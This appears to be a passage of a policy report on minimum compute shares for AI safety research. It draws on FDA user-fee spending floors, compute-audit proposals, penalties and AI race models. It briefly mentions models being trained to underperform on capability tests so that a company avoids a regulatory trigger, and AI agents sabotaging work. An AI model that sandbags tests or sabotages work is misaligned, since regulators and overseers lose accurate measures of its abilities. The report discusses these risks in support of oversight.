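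Outside funding can also replace a company's own spending instead of adding to it. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for safety research and a trust pays for another 4. If the company cuts its own contribution to 2, the total falls back to 6, even though nobody has diverted the trust's money. To prevent this, a donor would need a rule about how much the company spends from its own budget. US law uses this kind of rule to protect public spending on drug review when the industry pays fees.

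## Drug-review fees with spending floors set by US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines before companies may sell them, and under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 it charges those companies fees that help pay for the reviews. Congress could have used the fees as a reason to cut the FDA's ordinary budget, just as a company might cut its own safety spending once an outside trust starts to pay. So the law makes the fees conditional on continued public spending and limits what the FDA can buy with them.

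### The bargain of 1992

In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to decide on a new drug. It estimated that each month of delay cost the manufacturer $10 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). The agency wanted to hire more reviewers and had spent decades asking for the power to charge fees. Drug companies had generally opposed fees because they thought the Treasury might keep the money. They changed their minds when the FDA agreed to target times for its reviews and the fee bill ensured that fees would add to public funding instead of replacing it. The first application fee was about $100,000, equal to the cost of seven hours of delay by the FDA's estimate.

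Drug companies now pay a fee for most applications and an annual fee for most approved products. The FDA pools this money, which is ring-fenced, so the agency may spend it only on the "process for the review of human drug applications", a term the law defines in detail.

### Conditions on using the fees

The law sets three conditions, known as triggers, that Congress and the FDA must meet every year. The figures for fiscal year 2025 come from the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

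| Condition | Required | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Congress funds the whole FDA at its 1997 level or higher, after inflation | $1,594 million | $3,522 million |
| Congress approves the collection of fees in a spending act | Approval of an amount | $1,422 million, plus any excess collected |
| The FDA spends at least as much ordinary funding on drug review as in 1997, after inflation | $288 million | $399 million |

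The FDA must refund drug companies' fees if Congress gives the whole agency too little funding. It also may not use the fees if it moves too much of its ordinary funding from drug review to other work. This second rule is a spending floor, though the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees* allows spending to fall slightly below it.

If the agency spent $100 million of ordinary funding on drug review in the baseline year and prices have since risen by 50%, the floor is now $150 million.

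| Ordinary funding spent on review | Shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million | None | The FDA may use the fees |
| $146 million | 2.7 percent | The FDA may use the fees, because the law tolerates 3 percent |
| $143 million | 4.7 percent | The FDA may use the fees but must charge $2.5 million less in a later year |
| $140 million | 6.7 percent | The FDA may not use the fees |

Falling far below the spending floor would be disastrous for the FDA. In 2025, fees covered $1.36 billion, or 77 percent, of the cost of drug review. If the agency had cut its non-fee spending on review by a little over $126 million, it would have lost the use of those fees.

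### How much the floor protected

The FDA spent more than the floor required in every year from 1993 to 2001 and from 2021 to 2025. But the floor rises only with inflation, and the cost of drug review has grown much faster. Ordinary funding paid for 64 percent of drug review in 1997 and 23 percent in 2025. A floor that preserved the 1997 share would have required about $1.1 billion in 2025 instead of $288 million.

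The condition on the FDA's total funding is looser still, since Congress could have cut the agency's 2025 appropriation by more than half without violating it. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, argues that the fees give Congress less reason to fund the agency. The floor limits how far Congress can cut funding but doesn't remove the incentive to cut it.

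Until 2002 the floor followed the lower of inflation and growth in domestic government spending, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*. This probably explains why the floor fell from $127.0 million in 1995 to $124.3 million in 1996, although prices were rising. Congress then changed the baseline year from 1992 to 1997, when the FDA had spent well above the minimum, so the floor jumped by 18 percent. An agency that knew the baseline year in advance would have good reason to spend less that year.

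### Faster reviews and fewer staff elsewhere

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) that drug-review staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300 full-time equivalents between 1993 and 2001. The median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs, and from 21 months to 6 for drugs expected to bring large benefits. Approval times for biologics, such as vaccines, did not improve steadily, and were 15 months in 1993 and 22 months in 2001.

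Researchers disagree about how much the fees sped up drug review. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* attributes a 50 percent increase in review speed to them. But a Michigan and Harvard study found that the fee programme had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). Both could be partly right if extra reviewers speed up decisions regardless of who pays their salaries. In that case Congress could have achieved the same result with ordinary funding, but it hadn't provided the money.

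Between 1992 and 2000, staffing for FDA activities outside the ring-fence, including food safety, generic drugs and medical devices, fell 15 percent, from 7,736 full-time equivalents to 6,571. The FDA reported that it was inspecting fewer device manufacturers and no longer routinely inspected those that made lower-risk products.

FDA officials told GAO that the floor was partly responsible. They couldn't tell exactly how much the agency had spent on drug review until the end of the year, so it spent extra to be sure of meeting the floor. In seven of the nine years to 2001, it exceeded the floor by 3 to 10 percent. Congress added the tolerance for small misses in 2002 to reduce this overspending.

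The floor was probably not the main cause of the staff losses. The FDA spent about $107 million above the floor over the nine years, some of it deliberately, to meet review deadlines. Over roughly the same period, the agency had to cover about $250 million in pay rises that Congress had ordered but not funded. The floor did influence where the cuts fell, because managers couldn't safely take the savings from drug review.

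This could happen again. FDA employees feared that a House spending bill for fiscal year 2026 would force the agency to cut other work to meet its spending floors, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026 Funding*. The drug programme had $111 million to spare in 2025, so the greater danger may have been in other programmes. The FDA's medical device fees have similar triggers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2017).

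### Safety work outside the fence

At first, Congress let the FDA spend drug-review fees only on checking drugs before they went on sale, although watching for side effects afterwards also protects patients. Congress expanded the range of work the fees could fund each time it renewed the law.

| Year | What Congress allowed the fees to pay for |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Reviewing an application, from submission to decision |
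| 1997 | Also meetings with companies once they had begun testing a drug in humans |
| 2002 | Also earlier development work, and safety monitoring for up to three years after approval |
| 2007 | Safety monitoring for as long as a drug is on sale |

For its first ten years, the law protected funding for the safety work that companies were waiting for and left most monitoring of approved drugs to compete for whatever ordinary funding remained. The 2002 renewal was expected to provide about $71 million over five years and pay for 100 more staff to monitor drugs on sale. The 2007 renewal added $225 million in fees for drug safety over the next five years. In 2008, fees still paid for only 25 percent of the drug programme's work after approval, compared with 58 percent of its work before approval.

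It is harder to show that the original boundary harmed patients. GAO found that companies withdrew, for safety reasons, 1.56 percent of the new drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.34 percent of those approved from 1997 to 2000. Over longer periods the difference almost disappears. Companies withdrew 6 of the 193 drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began (3.1 percent) and 9 of the 259 approved in the eight years after (3.5 percent). With one fewer withdrawal in the later period, the rates would have been almost the same.

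### Whether the fees buy influence

The companies that pay the fees also help negotiate the FDA's review targets. The terms proposed for 2028 to 2032 followed more than a year of talks between the agency and the industry, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The FDA relies on fees for three quarters of its review budget, so it has a lot to lose if Congress doesn't renew the current law, which expires at the end of September 2027.

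Public Citizen, in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate of Drug Withdrawals*, calls this a massive conflict of interest. Its 1998 survey of FDA reviewers found that they had opposed 27 drugs the agency approved in the previous three years. The share of reviewed drugs that won approval also rose, from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000. Neither figure proves that the fees weakened drug review, because reviewers can be wrong and companies may have submitted better applications after the FDA began using fees to advise them earlier.

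Defenders of the programme reply that paying a fee "in no way guarantees approval", as a speaker said at a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2002). Companies owe the application fee when they apply, whatever the FDA decides. They also pay an annual fee on approved products, but the law sets a revenue target and then calculates the fees needed to reach it, so one more approved drug mainly spreads the same total over more products rather than bringing the agency more money. The Michigan and Harvard researchers also found no sign that the FDA favoured larger companies, though this doesn't rule out influence by the industry as a whole.

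The deadlines have clearly affected how the FDA makes decisions. The agency can meet a deadline by sending any formal decision, including a letter saying that it will approve the drug once the company fixes certain problems, which starts another round of review. The share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54 percent in 1998 to 37 percent in 2001, and both the FDA and the industry acknowledged that the deadlines were adding rounds. In these cases the pressure led to delay rather than hasty approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) objects that the FDA initially turns down too many drugs that it later approves.

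Some evidence suggests that faster reviews also make drugs less safe. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that drugs given a faster priority review were twice as likely to need label changes after approval. But they also brought patients much larger health gains than other drugs did, so the two groups differ in more than review time. GAO found that reviewers skipped training to meet deadlines. Reviewers of biologics spent about 12 days a year on training and professional development, although the FDA recommended 20.

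### What a compute floor would need

A floor for safety compute would need a baseline, an adjustment for growth, a definition of which work counts, and someone who could withhold something from the company if it fell short.

The adjustment matters more for compute than for drug review because compute grows so quickly. A floor fixed at today's amount would soon protect only a tiny share of the total, as with OpenAI's 2023 pledge. A floor set as a share of all compute would avoid this, but someone would have to check total compute as well as safety compute. The baseline should also come from a period that has already ended, so the company can't lower it by cutting safety research in advance.

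The FDA's accounting partly addresses the problem of work that serves more than one purpose. Staff record their hours by activity, and when a contract serves several programmes, the FDA uses drug fees to pay only for drug review's share. An AI company could similarly count part of a training run as safety research, though someone would still have to decide how much.

Safety work outside the floor's definition could lose compute. Suppose a company uses 6 units of compute for research on deception, which the floor protects, and 4 for monitoring its models, which it doesn't. If executives want 3 units for a new product, they may take them from monitoring and leave it with 1. The company would still meet its floor, but its total safety compute would fall from 10 units to 7.

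A spending floor also doesn't protect any particular team whose work it covers. In April 2025 the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs, and a division that handled side-effect reports lost at least three quarters of its staff, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. The agency still met all three conditions on its drug fees that year.

The hardest part is finding something to withhold. In the earlier example, a company cut its own safety compute from 6 units to 2 after a trust began to provide another 4. The trust could instead give its 4 units only if the company kept providing 6. If the company then cut its contribution to 5, it would save 1 unit, but its safety researchers would lose that unit and the trust's 4. That would deter a company that valued the research, but one that saw it mainly as an expense might welcome the loss. The FDA's floor works because the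 agency badly needs the fees to pay its reviewers. A reluctant AI company would have to risk losing something its business needs, such as chips, a government contract or permission to sell a model.

### Why a public agency is an imperfect comparison

The FDA has no rival that could take its customers by spending less on review. It also reports its spending to Congress every year, whereas AI companies publish no comparable accounts of their compute. About 70 percent of the FDA's fee spending goes on pay, which is hard to change quickly. An AI company could meet an annual floor by giving its safety researchers very little compute until December and then more than they could use well, so a compute floor would probably have to apply every quarter or month.

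Drug companies also wanted the faster reviews their fees paid for, because they could start selling sooner. The Chamber of Commerce is now urging Congress to renew the programme early. Research into whether a future AI system might escape human control has no customers waiting for it in the same way. It is closer to the monitoring of drugs already on sale, which Congress excluded from fee funding for ten years.

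## Proposals for an audited minimum share of compute

Researchers have proposed several minimum shares of compute for safety research since 2024. In November 2026, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published a fairly detailed method for checking how a company uses its chips. The proposals are much less detailed about penalties for falling short of the minimum.

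### Where the numbers come from

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, contains the best-known proposal. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount Bengio and his co-authors considered comparable to funding for capabilities. The figure therefore reflects a judgment about priorities rather than an estimate of how much the research needs.

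The one-third target also applies to budgets, which include salaries. A company that spends $2 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on research staff could meet it by giving safety half of the staff budget and only a quarter of the compute. Including "ethical use" makes the target even easier to meet, since work on bias or privacy would presumably count.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that the US government require leading companies to use at least 25 percent of their total compute for safety research and at least 70 percent for serving customers. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The main aim is to slow the development of more powerful AI, and the customer minimum lets companies keep earning revenue. These minimums would take effect once AI can fully automate software engineering. Before then, the proposal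 calls for trying out a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

The group gives 25 percent only as an example, but it argues for starting at about 5 percent because a minimum that low would be acceptable even if a company effectively used all of it for capability research. Regulators could raise the minimum later if it seemed to produce progress on safety without much progress on capability.

How much a large minimum would slow capability research depends on spillover, the extent to which safety research also advances capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 percent of compute on safety would advance capability as much as spending 5 percent directly on capability research, a spillover *k* of 0.2. If capability research also received 5 percent of compute directly, it would advance as if it had 10 percent. If *k* were 0.6, it would advance as if it had 20 percent.

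The two minimums, 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, also leave little room for idle chips. A company with 7 percent of its chips idle can't meet both, because the three figures add up to 102 percent. A workable rule would have to count only the chips in use.

A more recent proposal ties the minimum to AI capabilities. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ptd proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The index combines results from many tests into one score. The highest score as of early November 2026 was 174, which Epoch AI gave to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

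The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where, by ptd's account, safety often takes at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The score of 205 appears to come from a comparison of damage. ptd puts the cost of the worst nuclear disaster at $700 billion and that of the most damaging AI attack, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, AI would become as dangerous as the worst nuclear accident at a score between

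169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ 6) ≈ 203 and 169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ 3) ≈ 208.

ptd concedes that this scaling is heavily simplified, and the answer depends on it. If danger doubled every 10 points, the same calculation would give a score between 238 and 248. The nuclear percentage is also a loose fit. Much of a plant's safety spending buys equipment that protects that plant, such as its containment building, which has more in common with monitoring a model in use than with research on future models.

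A trigger at 205 might also come too late. ptd cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at a score of about 210, which is only one doubling of danger above 205. ptd accepts that 25 percent at that stage looks like "a bad joke" beside stricter plans, but thinks it could happen and would set a precedent. Any trigger based on test scores also gives companies a reason to make their models underperform. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some of the tests private and having auditors look for training meant to lower the scores.

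The group acknowledges that a minimum share is a crude way to reduce risk. It would prefer that the government limit the risk each company may create, as judged by several outside assessors. Under such a limit, a company could gain from switching to a safer but less efficient kind of AI, a switch that a compute minimum wouldn't reward. But companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. A compute minimum is easier to check and applies equally to every leading company.

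### Publishing the research instead of judging it

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies be required to publish the research they do with the minimum share of compute, to stop them from relabelling other work as safety. Auditors would check that the company had published the results and code, and would not have to decide whether each project was about safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

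Having to publish can also hinder safety research. Researchers learn most about a company's newest models by experimenting with its real training code, but the company won't let them use that code if they have to publish it. They might study an older or simpler system instead, and their findings might not apply to the newest models. The group would therefore exempt from publication any code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see everything and make sure the company published any progress on capability.

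Each exception makes the rule depend more on auditors' judgement, which the rule was meant to avoid. Publishing also doesn't guarantee that the research is worth doing. A company could meet its minimum with a few very large experiments that taught researchers little, and an auditor who checked only for publication would have to accept them. One safeguard is the option to donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which have more reason to use it well.

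The group also proposes a version that doesn't require full publication. Auditors would check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in its own models. The government would then adjust the minimum to account for that gain.

### From job logs to a public figure

Dean and Larsen propose that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let an independent auditor check the figures. Each company would start by logging every job on its chips, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and who ran it. For research jobs, the log would link to the code, the datasets, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. For customer jobs, the log would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trained on that text. The log would also include transcripts, except where the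 company has agreed not to keep a customer's data.

The company would then convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100. The result can depend heavily on the conversion rate. If safety research runs on 20 old chips and everything else on 80 new ones, and each new chip counts as two old ones, safety gets 11 percent of compute. If each new chip counts as four, safety gets 6 percent. Both rates could be defensible for the same chip because, as Epoch AI points out, inference can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion rates so that outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

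Next, AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capability research and other uses. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were spare, out of service or not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, idle chips account for 7 percent of compute and safety research for 4 percent. A company that overstated its idle compute by 2 percentage points could therefore hide work that used half as much compute as its safety research.

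The public report might appear every two weeks. It would give the split, the method, the conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random so that a project with twice the compute would be twice as likely to appear.

Such a sample could be quite effective. If a fraction *f* of the compute in this category really belongs to capability research, the chance that at least one of 30 descriptions covers such work is about

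1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰.

A single sample has a 96 percent chance of catching the error if a tenth of the compute is in the wrong category, and a 45 percent chance if a fiftieth is. Over six reports with fresh samples, the chance of catching the smaller error rises to 97 percent. These figures assume that a reader can recognise capability research from a short description, and a company has a strong incentive to make that difficult.

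### The same company under different minimums

Dean and Larsen use their disclosures mainly to support a cap on capability research. A cap does not guarantee a minimum for safety, because a company could obey it by giving all the freed compute to customers. In their example of a company that slows down, capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent of all compute. Of the 46 percentage points freed, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers that screen for misuse and only 7 to research with minimal effect on capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year, though they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

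If all research with minimal effect on capabilities counts as safety research, their two examples give these safety shares.

| How the share is measured | Before the slowdown | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, of all compute | 4% | 11% |
| Safety research, of compute in use | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Safety research, of research compute | 5.9% | 37% |
| Safety research and classifiers, of all compute | 8% | 22% |

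Before the slowdown, the company would fail a 5 percent minimum on all compute but pass one on research compute. Anthropic's estimate of about 6 percent for a week in July was a share of research compute, according to EconoTimes, so Anthropic could also fail the first minimum and pass the second.

After the slowdown, the company would give safety more than a third of its research compute, which would satisfy Bengio and his co-authors if they had meant compute. Safety would still get less than 25 percent of all compute, though it would reach 22 percent if the classifiers counted as safety. Its share of research compute rises so sharply partly because the company does much less research. If the company cut capability research to 19 percent of all compute and left safety at 4, safety's share of research compute would triple to 17 percent, even though safety got no more chips. A minimum share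 of all compute couldn't be met this way, but someone would have to decide whether to take the chips from customers or from capability research, which is the question Gan's model addresses.

### Telling safety research from capability research

The hardest jobs to classify are those whose purpose depends on what the company does with the result. A team might train a model to find mistakes in code written by other AI models. The company could use it to catch an AI agent sabotaging its work, which is safety, but could also use it to grade answers while training a better coding model, which is capability research. The training run would use the same code, data and chips in both cases, and the company might not decide between the uses until months after it had reported the compute.

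Dean and Larsen would count a job as capability research if it helped capabilities at all, even if it also helped safety. Westover and Sheffield, who also lean towards over-counting capability research, set three tests for a good definition. Limiting whatever counts as capability research should substantially slow AI progress, the limit should still do so if companies redescribe their projects, and experts should largely agree about how to classify a given project. The simplest definition that passes all three would count everything an AI company does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition so that companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to their models. If the narrower definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping its exemptions for safety research and product development.

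They also treat small jobs as negligible, which saves auditors a great deal of work. If a researcher's afternoon of analysis ran on a single chip, auditors don't need to decide whether it was about safety.

A rule that counts mixed safety and capability projects as capability research suits a cap on capability compute better than a minimum for safety compute. The rule makes a cap hard to cheat, though the company loses some flexibility. Applied to a minimum, it would give a company no credit for safety methods that also made its models more useful, however much they reduced the risk. Managers might then move chips from such a method to a less valuable study just because the study would count. But if mixed projects counted in full toward the minimum, the company could meet it with work it would have funded anyway.

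A regulator could publish advance rulings on common kinds of project, as tax authorities do, and revise them as companies found ways around them. Companies could then better predict how familiar methods would be treated. The rulings would help less with new research, where neither the company nor the auditor may know what the work will be good for.

### What an auditor has to establish

A log can be accurate about the jobs it records and still omit others. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see matches the reported split and that the company has no other compute in use. Checking the total is especially important for a minimum share, because a company could make safety's share look larger by leaving out chips that do capability research. If a company uses 10 units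 for safety and 90 for everything else but reports only 40 of the 90, its reported safety share doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

Lifland argues that most other ways of slowing AI need the same check. One alternative would make companies wait before using their newest models for AI research, but a company could break that rule on chips the auditor didn't know about. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates limits on research compute about as highly as such delays, or slightly higher, and concludes that using both would be ideal.

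Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat. They estimate that the error could stay at about 6 percent even under strong pressure if companies accepted additional auditing measures.

Its usefulness for a safety minimum depends on whether the 6 percent is a share of all compute or of each reported figure. If auditors could misplace 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4 percent that the example company gives to safety research. The true share behind a reported 4 percent could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent, and a company that reported 25 percent might use only 19. An error of that size would matter less for a cap intended to cut capability research from 66 percent to 20. If the error were instead 6 percent of each reported figure, a reported 4 percent would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

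Executives may conspire to report false figures, a possibility Dean and Larsen include, but employees may also hide work from their own leaders. Managers may learn to satisfy the measure without anyone lying outright, for example by classifying doubtful projects generously or relying on work done elsewhere. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they have not done such things, so that a company that had done them would be making a false statement rather than just interpreting the measure conveniently.

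An auditor needs access that few outsiders have had. The AI Futures Project imagines auditors working inside companies much like privileged employees. Anthropic plans to give the outside evaluators who monitor its figures about the same access as its own risk assessors.

Even when an auditor has good access, the public may have little to examine. This happened when Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. An audit of safety compute might end the same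 way, with the public seeing a percentage and the auditor's opinion but not the projects behind them.

### What a false figure would cost

The penalty for a false figure depends on where the company publishes it. Dean and Larsen would have companies first publish the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires from large AI developers. Companies would then move the figures as soon as possible to financial filings or to disclosures required by a regulation with real penalties.

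| Where the figure appears | Penalty if it is false | Penalty if it is accurate but low |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary post | Embarrassment, and possible legal claims if it misled customers or investors | None |
| SB 53 framework | Up to $1 million per violation, if California's attorney general sues | None, unless the framework promises a higher share |
| Securities filing | Investor lawsuits, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission and, for deliberate fraud, prosecution | None |
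| Report under a law that sets a minimum | Whatever that law provides | Whatever that law provides |

SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a company that wrote a 10 percent safety minimum into its framework would let the state enforce it. But the company could remove the minimum at any time, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

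The maximum fine is also tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic brings in $6.70 of revenue per dollar of compute by the earlier calculation, so the revenue from about $150,000 of compute for paying customers would cover the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity and the discomfort of employees who know the truth would probably deter a company more.

Securities law has much heavier penalties, and the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its regular financial reports. Dean and Larsen expect that executives and directors facing such liability would check the figures carefully. But securities law exists to protect investors, who may not lose anything when a company neglects safety. If a company reported using 6 percent of its compute for safety but used only 2, the other 4 percent probably went to work that earned more. A court might decide that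 the false figure did not matter to investors, unless the scandal hurt the share price.

Only a law that set a minimum could penalise a company for giving safety very little compute if the company reported its share accurately. Such a law could also make up for weak audits with larger fines. If breaking the rule gained a company $600 million and auditors had a 20 percent chance of noticing, the fine would have to be at least $3 billion to remove the expected profit. At an 80 percent chance, $750 million would be enough. The AI Futures Project suggests that with harsh enough penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their compute.

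### No legal minimum by late 2026

No law in force appears to set a minimum share of compute for safety research. California's SB 53 requires companies to describe their safety practices, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but neither specifies how much compute companies must use for this work.

Proposals for new laws had not reached that point either. In mid-November, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that people who wanted to slow AI had yet to agree on what that meant in practice, and that the work would eventually have to include the text of a bill. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits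 to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of development overall. The outline does not include a minimum share of compute for safety research, though limits on capability research could free some compute for safety research.

The evaluators in Amodei's outline could check whether companies meet a compute minimum if Congress later adopted one. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has encouraged similar steps across the industry. The AI Futures Project thinks that the government could start slowing AI development with almost no preparation, but that creating an agency that can compel audits may take an act of Congress.

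## When competition makes a pledge worth breaking

Without a legal minimum, a company that pledges a share of its compute to safety research makes a self-enforcing promise, which it keeps only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, explain how such promises can work inside a company. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. But a boss can promise to let certain decisions stand, and may keep that promise so that later ones are believed. The temptation to break it depends partly on what the boss knows. A chief executive who watches revenue per chip every day will notice whenever the safety team's chips could earn more elsewhere.

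### The cost of breaking a promise

A simplified version of this reasoning gives a condition for keeping a compute pledge. Let *G* be the one-time gain from using the pledged compute for something else, and *p* the chance that outsiders find out. If they do, the company loses *L* in every later year, because customers leave, researchers resign or regulators become stricter. Let *d* be the weight its leaders give to next year's money relative to this year's. The later losses are then worth *dL* + *d*²*L* + … today, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*) × *L*. The company keeps the pledge if

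*G* ≤ *p* × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *L*.

Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year on compute, close to Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and has pledged 15 percent of that to safety research. If it gains a dollar for each dollar it moves back out of safety research, *G* is $6 billion. The table shows how large the yearly loss *L* must be for the company to keep its pledge.

| Chance of detection | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.7 | *d* = 0.5 |
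|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $1.3 billion | $5.1 billion | $12 billion |
| 90 percent | $0.7 billion | $2.9 billion | $6.7 billion |

Better audits that raise the chance of detection from 50 to 90 percent nearly halve the required loss, *L*. But lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies *L* by nine, and no audit can fully offset that increase. Even if detection were certain, *L* would have to be $6 billion when *d* is 0.5.

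Leaders can have a low *d* without being impatient. If they think there is an even chance that the race will end within a year, with one company so far ahead that its reputation hardly matters, their *d* is at most 0.5. A company that expects the race to end soon is therefore much harder to hold to a pledge, and it may be approaching the most dangerous stage of development.

The pledge also has to be worth more to the company than *L*, because *L* is the company's loss after subtracting what it saves by dropping the pledge. Once outsiders have caught the company, it has little reason to keep paying for the pledge, so it saves $6 billion a year from then on. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.9, keeping the pledge must bring in trust and goodwill worth about $7.3 billion a year.

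The gain from breaking the pledge also changes from year to year, so a pledge that holds in ordinary years can fail in the first year that chips are scarce. If each dollar moved back gained three dollars during a shortage, *G* would be $18 billion. For the pledge to hold, *L* would then have to be $4 billion at the higher value of *d* and $36 billion at the lower.

AI companies show little sign of having faced losses on this scale. OpenAI's revenue kept growing after reports that it had left its safety team severely short of compute, although it did lose researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

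### Racing for first place

Rivals can raise *G*, because a company that gives compute to safety research may lose its lead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each of *n* teams has a random level of ability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is enmity, or how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

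If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra risk matters to the team only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. So each team cuts more. With *µ* equal to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

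| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and reducing enmity between them always makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know about one another's abilities than when they know nothing. These results depend on each team choosing its safety level only once, with no chance to respond to its rivals.

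*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching human-level AI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays human-level AI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

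In the same model, a company can benefit from making a pledge on its own. If it convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Rivals that expect it to break the pledge have no reason to slow down. The model also gives a reason not to simply restrict compute. More resources always bring human-level AI sooner, but where there are few competitors they can lower the risk, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety.

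Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that rivalry affects safety choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices depended on early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as on participants' appetite for risk. A company's board has more time to deliberate than these participants did, but it also has far more to lose by coming second.

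### Who should give up the compute

A company's pledge is harder to keep if the compute comes from some uses rather than others. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, a regulator minimises the risk of catastrophe without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any capability by more than 12 months.

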